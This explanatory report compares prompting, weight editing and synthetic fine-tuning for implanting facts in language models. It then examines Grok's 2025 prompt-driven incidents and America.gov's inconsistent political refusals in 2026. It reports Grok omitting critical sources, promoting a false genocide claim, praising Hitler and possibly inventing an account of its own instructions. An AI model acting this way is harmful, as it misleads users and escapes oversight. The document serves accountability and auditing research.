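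This is better evidence than the belief rate, but training could also have weakened the signal. For a separate set of false statements outside the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones, which suggests that the signal for false statements in the system prompt was weaker in general. The readings also did not predict which facts would survive objections in the model without reinforcement learning, and the relationship was only moderate in the model with it.

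### Comparisons that favour prompting

Prompting looks stronger when the test requires drawing conclusions from a new fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of questions that tests whether related answers change after an edit, such as a person's siblings after a change of mother. They found that putting the new fact in the prompt scored better than the weight editing methods they tried.

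MQuAKE (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of questions that take several steps to answer. If a country has a new prime minister, for instance, the model must also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. Zhong, Wu and colleagues' method kept the new facts in a store outside the model, split each question into smaller ones and checked the answers against the store. This worked much better than editing the weights.

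Fu and colleagues compared several methods on MQuAKE with large numbers of edits. The details of the prompt matter in this comparison. The table gives each method's scores on related questions, which Fu and colleagues treat as a test of multi-step reasoning.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Falcon3 10B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact and demonstrations in the prompt | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT | 64.0% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
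| AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 71.7% | 76.7% |
| Retrieved fact and trained reasoning | 92.0% | 92.7% | 92.2% |

AlphaEdit beat the ordinary in-context method, but both were far behind the trained retrieval method described earlier. The retrieval method had an advantage because it was trained using 2,000 examples from MQuAKE. Still, it performed best while keeping the new facts outside the model's weights.

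Prompting also handled facts that did not fit a simple form. On WikiUpdate, where the new information comes as ordinary text, the in-context method scored between 64% and 72%, while the weight editors scored zero because they could not accept such text. AlphaEdit also took over 100 times as long as the in-context method to make ten edits and answer. But AlphaEdit was much better at changing the sentiment a model expressed about a subject. After 1,000 edits on Llama 3, it scored 76%, compared with 41% for the in-context method.

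Comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning give similar results. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) found that retrieving relevant text consistently helped models answer factual questions more than training them on the text did, for both familiar and new information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues put the same invented facts either in the context or in the training data. Models often generalized more flexibly from the context to reversals and other simple inferences. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included such inferences, written out by a model.

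These results are consistent with the success of SDF, since its varied documents state many of a fact's consequences. The comparisons that favour context also seldom test whether the model will defend its answer.

### How the choice of test changes the ranking

The two studies of belief depth would score the same reply differently. Suppose a prompted model writes, "According to the information provided, cakes bake at 450°F," and uses that temperature in a recipe. Slocum and colleagues would probably count this as a success in a practical task, while Sutradhar and Roger would count it as a failure because the model named its source. Researchers studying how a model behaves when it holds a false belief need Sutradhar and Roger's standard, but the operator of a health chatbot might prefer replies that name their source, since users could then check them.

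Which method works better also depends on how often users challenge the fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompted model answers 98% of plain questions correctly but only 40% of challenges, while a model trained with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) answers 95% and 90% correctly. If 5% of the questions are challenges, prompting succeeds 95.1% of the time and SDF 94.8%. If 20% are challenges, the figures are 86% and 94%. The two methods perform equally well when about 6% of questions are challenges, so an operator should find out how often users dispute the fact before paying for fine-tuning.

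The table below compares the three methods for an operator. The column on fine-tuning refers to SDF.

| | Prompting | Weight editing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The system prompt or retrieved documents | A copy of the weights | A copy of the weights, or a provider that offers training |
| Cost per fact | A few sentences to write, plus extra text to process with each question | A short calculation, after some preparation for each model | About $16 to $80 for the documents in one study, plus training |
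| Number of facts | A handful in a fixed prompt; many more with retrieval | Thousands in one batch; long series of edits can ruin a model | Usually one account per run; one experiment put 40 facts into a model |
| Reversibility | Delete the text | Restore a saved copy of the weights | Restore the saved weights or remove the added LoRA matrices |
| Side effects | Can change answers about similar facts, but only while the text is present | Can damage neighbouring facts and the quality of longer replies | Can make the model raise the subject too often and accept more invented names |
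| Robustness | Weak when users argue or the context contains contrary evidence | Weak for complex accounts; later training can erase edits | Strong against argument unless the fact is egregious; weak against contrary documents |
| Ease of inspection | Anyone with the full context can read it, but users usually cannot | A comparison with the old weights reveals a change, but not its meaning | The training documents are readable if the operator keeps them; the weights are not |

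## Public chatbots steered by hidden instructions: Grok and America.gov

Researchers running a controlled experiment know exactly what the prompt contains, but users of a public chatbot usually don't. When its answers change, they have to guess the cause from the answers themselves, the operator's statements and any instructions that become public. This has happened repeatedly with Grok and America.gov. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and answers questions on his social network, X. America.gov is a US government site that answers questions about federal services.

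### Grok in February and May 2025

X users can tag Grok in a post and get a short public reply. In February 2025, some of them asked who spread the most misinformation and had Grok display its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had removed it when users pointed it out.

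The instruction was about sources and didn't give Grok a different answer. On 24 February, the day after Babuschkin's statements, Fortune (2025) quoted a reply from Grok saying that Musk "amplifies disinformation". The instruction had presumably stopped Grok from giving this answer without changing its weights or the posts it could search.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence of organised killings of white farmers in South Africa. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

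xAI did not disclose how the prompt had changed. Grok's own replies described an instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* warns that a chatbot is not a reliable witness, since it can invent an instruction as easily as any other text.

If that was the instruction, it controlled the subject of Grok's replies better than their content. Czopek quotes Grok's answer to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay. The answer never mentioned baseball and misleadingly called the genocide claim "highly debated", but it also said that South African courts and officials had called the claim "imagined".

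That month Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis murdered around six million Jews. xAI did not make clear whether this statement was related to the same change, so it is poor evidence of what the instruction could do.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised new checks on changes to the prompt, because, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes, whoever made this one had got around the existing review.

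### The July 2025 changes

In June, Grok answered a question about political violence by saying that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". His long-term plan was to change Grok's weights. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes his proposal to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain it on the result, because there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". Musk also asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. Czopek found that their suggestions included many falsehoods, such as the claim that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real.

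Changing the prompt was quicker. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were "well substantiated". Soon afterwards, Fortune (2025) reported a reply from Grok that described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

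On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline temporarily. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes a post made on Grok's account that evening, which promised to ban hate speech before Grok posts and mentioned improving the model's training.

Observers and xAI have offered several explanations. Willison first suspected the published instructions about media bias and political incorrectness. xAI later blamed a different set of instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and old code that let users' posts, some of them extremist, influence Grok. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. He then blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*.

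Grok's weights probably mattered too. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to the prompt can't push other companies' models into this sort of behaviour. But Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out that training data would not explain why Grok became so antisemitic after a single update. Both could be right if the prompt made Grok more likely to produce a kind of writing it had already learned or was reading in users' posts. An instruction not to fear giving offence makes Grok more likely to write like anyone who writes that way, including extremists.

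Musk seems to have reached a similar view, that a prompt could not fix what came from the underlying model. Private Eye quotes him admitting that it was "surprisingly hard to avoid" both answers he considers woke and "mechahitler". He also complained about garbage in the training data.

xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, and a new problem appeared. When users asked the new model what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), was that Grok reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and ought to align itself with the company. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the jokes about MechaHitler. xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", and another not to trust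 outside sources about Grok's identity. Here the operator was using the prompt to limit the influence of text that the model itself had fetched.

### How far the prompts moved Grok's answers

The best measurement comes from a New York Times analysis published in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked Grok these questions through its programming interface, adding the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. New England Public Media (2025) reports that the analysis covered thousands of answers, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

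Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". This doesn't strictly contradict its June reply about deaths, since one side could cause more incidents and the other more deaths. An instruction can change a reader's impression by leading the model to choose a different measure.

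By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article excerpted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An instruction to be politically incorrect leaves the model to supply its own position on each of the 41 questions.

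The reporters also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is strong evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant. The comparison over time is weaker evidence, because xAI changed models between the prompts of 6 and 11 July. It isolates the effect of the prompts only if the reporters used the same model throughout.

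On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier Grok prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. According to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*, later adjustments moved Grok closer to neutral again.

A separate test suggests that the choice of questions also affects the result. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes, asking each question three times in new conversations. On the Political Compass Test, Grok had moved clearly to the right since an earlier study, but on the Pew Research Center's quiz it came out as an "establishment liberal". Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning. The Times experiment is better evidence about the cause because it varied the prompts and Brookings did not, though fine-tuning may also have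 contributed.

Brookings also tested two chatbots from conservative social networks. Arya, from Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question, which Brookings attributes to fine-tuning, but it answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently and sometimes scrambled the words of its replies. Truth Search, from Truth Social, cited only a few outlets, all conservative, but scored on the liberal side of both quizzes. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question, so they may have had little influence on the answer. An operator who chooses a chatbot's sources to control its claims can't tell from the citations whether this worked.

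### America.gov in September 2026

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and technology for the government, runs it. The site uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*).

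On the first day, the Associated Press asked the chatbot about several of Trump's favourite subjects, and ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports the answers. The chatbot replied that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. It attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions, and it called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which Trump has renamed the Department of War. When asked about a third term, it cited the constitutional limit of two terms.

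While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began refusing to answer some questions. It told the Associated Press that it could not answer "political questions" about the 2020 election, Trump's impeachments or his felony convictions.

*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot's answers varied among Axios staff the next morning. At about 9:15, Lotz asked who had won in 2020 and got the reply "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." The chatbot also refused to answer a question about what official documents say about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. An editor in New Jersey got refusals too, but the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. In Florida, two wordings of the election question got different responses. By the time Axios published the article that afternoon, Lotz was getting the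 original answers again.

The refusals covered only some of the topics that might embarrass the president. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on 30 September the chatbot declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but cited official price data to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

The White House said that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". It had already responded to an enquiry from CNN on launch day, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). In its statement, the White House neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had changed the chatbot's instructions. Fortune ran the Associated Press report as *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*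 (Weissert, 2026) and added a headline saying that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, but the report itself says only that the answers changed.

### Why the answers may have changed

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, offered Axios three innocent explanations. The election question might be borderline political for the model, so that whether it answered or refused would be a matter of chance, as with the topic bans described earlier. Gemini and Grok might treat the question differently. Or some users might have seen stored replies, since America.gov says it may cache answers for up to two hours.

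The Brookings tests make the difference between the models plausible, since Gemini was the only chatbot that consistently refused to answer the political quizzes. If America.gov sent some users to Gemini and others to Grok, the same question could get a refusal in New Jersey and an answer in Arkansas. But the quizzes covered opinions, the models tested were a year older, and the government's own instructions could override either model's usual behavior.

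Caching alone can't explain a refusal, because the software has to produce a refusal before it can store one. But caching could make a chance refusal look like a deliberate policy. If a borderline question happened to produce a refusal, everyone who typed the same words might see it for the next two hours, and the next newly generated response might then answer the question. It would look as if the operator had imposed a ban and lifted it, even though the operator had changed nothing.

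Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but added that the guardrails might be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. The timing fits the second explanation, since the refusals began during the launch event, soon after the chatbot had first contradicted the president. The uneven results are at most weak evidence against it, because a new instruction could reach some servers before others, or make refusals more likely but not certain. The return of the old answers could mean that someone removed the instruction, or that there never was one.

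More than one of these explanations could be true. Someone may have tightened the rules slightly, which moved the election question to the boundary of what they allowed, where chance, routing and caching determined each reply. The GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the guardrails, and the chatbot refused to share its instructions. Without the configuration and its change history, outsiders cannot tell which explanations are right.

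### Refusal, emphasis and falsehood

The instructions behind these episodes asked for different things, and they did not all work equally well.

| Chatbot | What the instructions asked for | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Answers that left out Musk, until xAI removed the instruction |
| Grok, May 2025 | Give a specific response on a political topic | The topic in unrelated replies, at least once with evidence against the claim |
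| Grok, July 2025 | Distrust the media and don't avoid politically incorrect claims | Political answers that moved mostly to the right, and posts praising Hitler |
| America.gov, September 2026 | Unknown, but replies mention a limit on political commentary | Refusals for some users and accurate answers for others |

Omissions and changes of emphasis were easier to produce than a consistent falsehood. In the experiments described earlier, a single false sentence in the prompt was often enough to make a model state a falsehood. But apart from the May instruction, whose wording xAI did not disclose, none of the known instructions to Grok stated a particular false fact. They described an attitude and left the specific claims to the model.

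America.gov would be harder to steer into a falsehood, because it retrieves official documents. A claim in its instructions that Trump won in 2020 would conflict with election records in the context as well as with the model's stored knowledge. Refusing to answer avoids that conflict and avoids asserting anything false, although calling an election result "political commentary" may lead some users to think that the result is a matter of opinion.

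### Publishing prompts and testing outputs

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025. This put xAI and Anthropic among the few major AI companies to publish their prompts, according to a report by The Verge reproduced in TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. xAI keeps the prompts for its chat assistant and the Grok account on X in a public collection.

Publishing system prompts lets users see an operator's instructions and when they changed, and discourages instructions that the operator would be ashamed to defend. Babuschkin made this argument in a February 2025 post that he later deleted: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Old prompts are also useful to auditors, and the Times could not have tested their effects without them.

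Asking a chatbot for its hidden instructions is a poor substitute for reading them. America.gov's chatbot refuses to reveal its instructions, and Grok's account of its May instruction may be partly invented. In July 2025, a user reported that the most expensive version of Grok would not reveal its prompt, but Willison later noted that a display fault could have caused the apparent refusal.

Published prompts can also be incomplete. xAI blamed the July posts on a sentence about offending people who are politically correct, but Willison found that this sentence had never appeared in the company's public collection of prompts. He argues that the collection should update automatically whenever xAI starts using a new prompt.

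Even a complete prompt tells a reader only what the operator wants. Anna Neumann and Jat Singh, who study accountability in AI systems, and Holli Sargeant, a legal scholar at Cambridge, develop this argument in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026). They are responding to proposals for a US regulator of advanced AI and to rules that require models to be "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Their case against treating prompts as the main evidence has three parts:

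- An instruction's effect varies with the model, the task, the phrasing and the length of the context, so a regulator who approves the text may certify an intention that the model does not carry out.
- People and models may interpret the same words differently. "Truth-seeking" could mean giving sources, stating uncertainty or rejecting false premises, and a regulator would have to decide which.
- A company could publish an acceptable prompt and obtain different behaviour through fine-tuning or hidden code.

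The July incident supports the first point. Grok's instructions allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated. A reviewer who read that would have been unlikely to predict that Grok would praise Hitler.

Neumann and colleagues want auditors to test a system's outputs as people use it, in several contexts and languages. The tests should look for needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and auditors should repeat them after each update. The researchers still see value in documentation, as long as it records each version, the reason for the change, who approved it and how reliably the prompt produces the intended behaviour.

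An audit of America.gov would need far more replies than journalists could collect in a morning. If the true refusal rate is p, the standard error of an estimate from n independent replies is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a refusal rate of 50% and 100 replies, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A rise from 20% on Tuesday to 60% on Wednesday would be unmistakable, whereas an auditor with four or five replies a day could easily miss it or see a change that never happened. The auditor would also have to allow for the cache, since 100 copies of one question sent within two hours might all return the same stored reply. Varying the wording and spreading the questions over several days would help.

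Such an audit could show that refusals had become more common, but not why. To find the cause, the auditor would need the prompts, the record of which model produced each reply, and the log of changes. These records will become more important in 2027, when the government plans to let people apply for services such as Medicare through America.gov.
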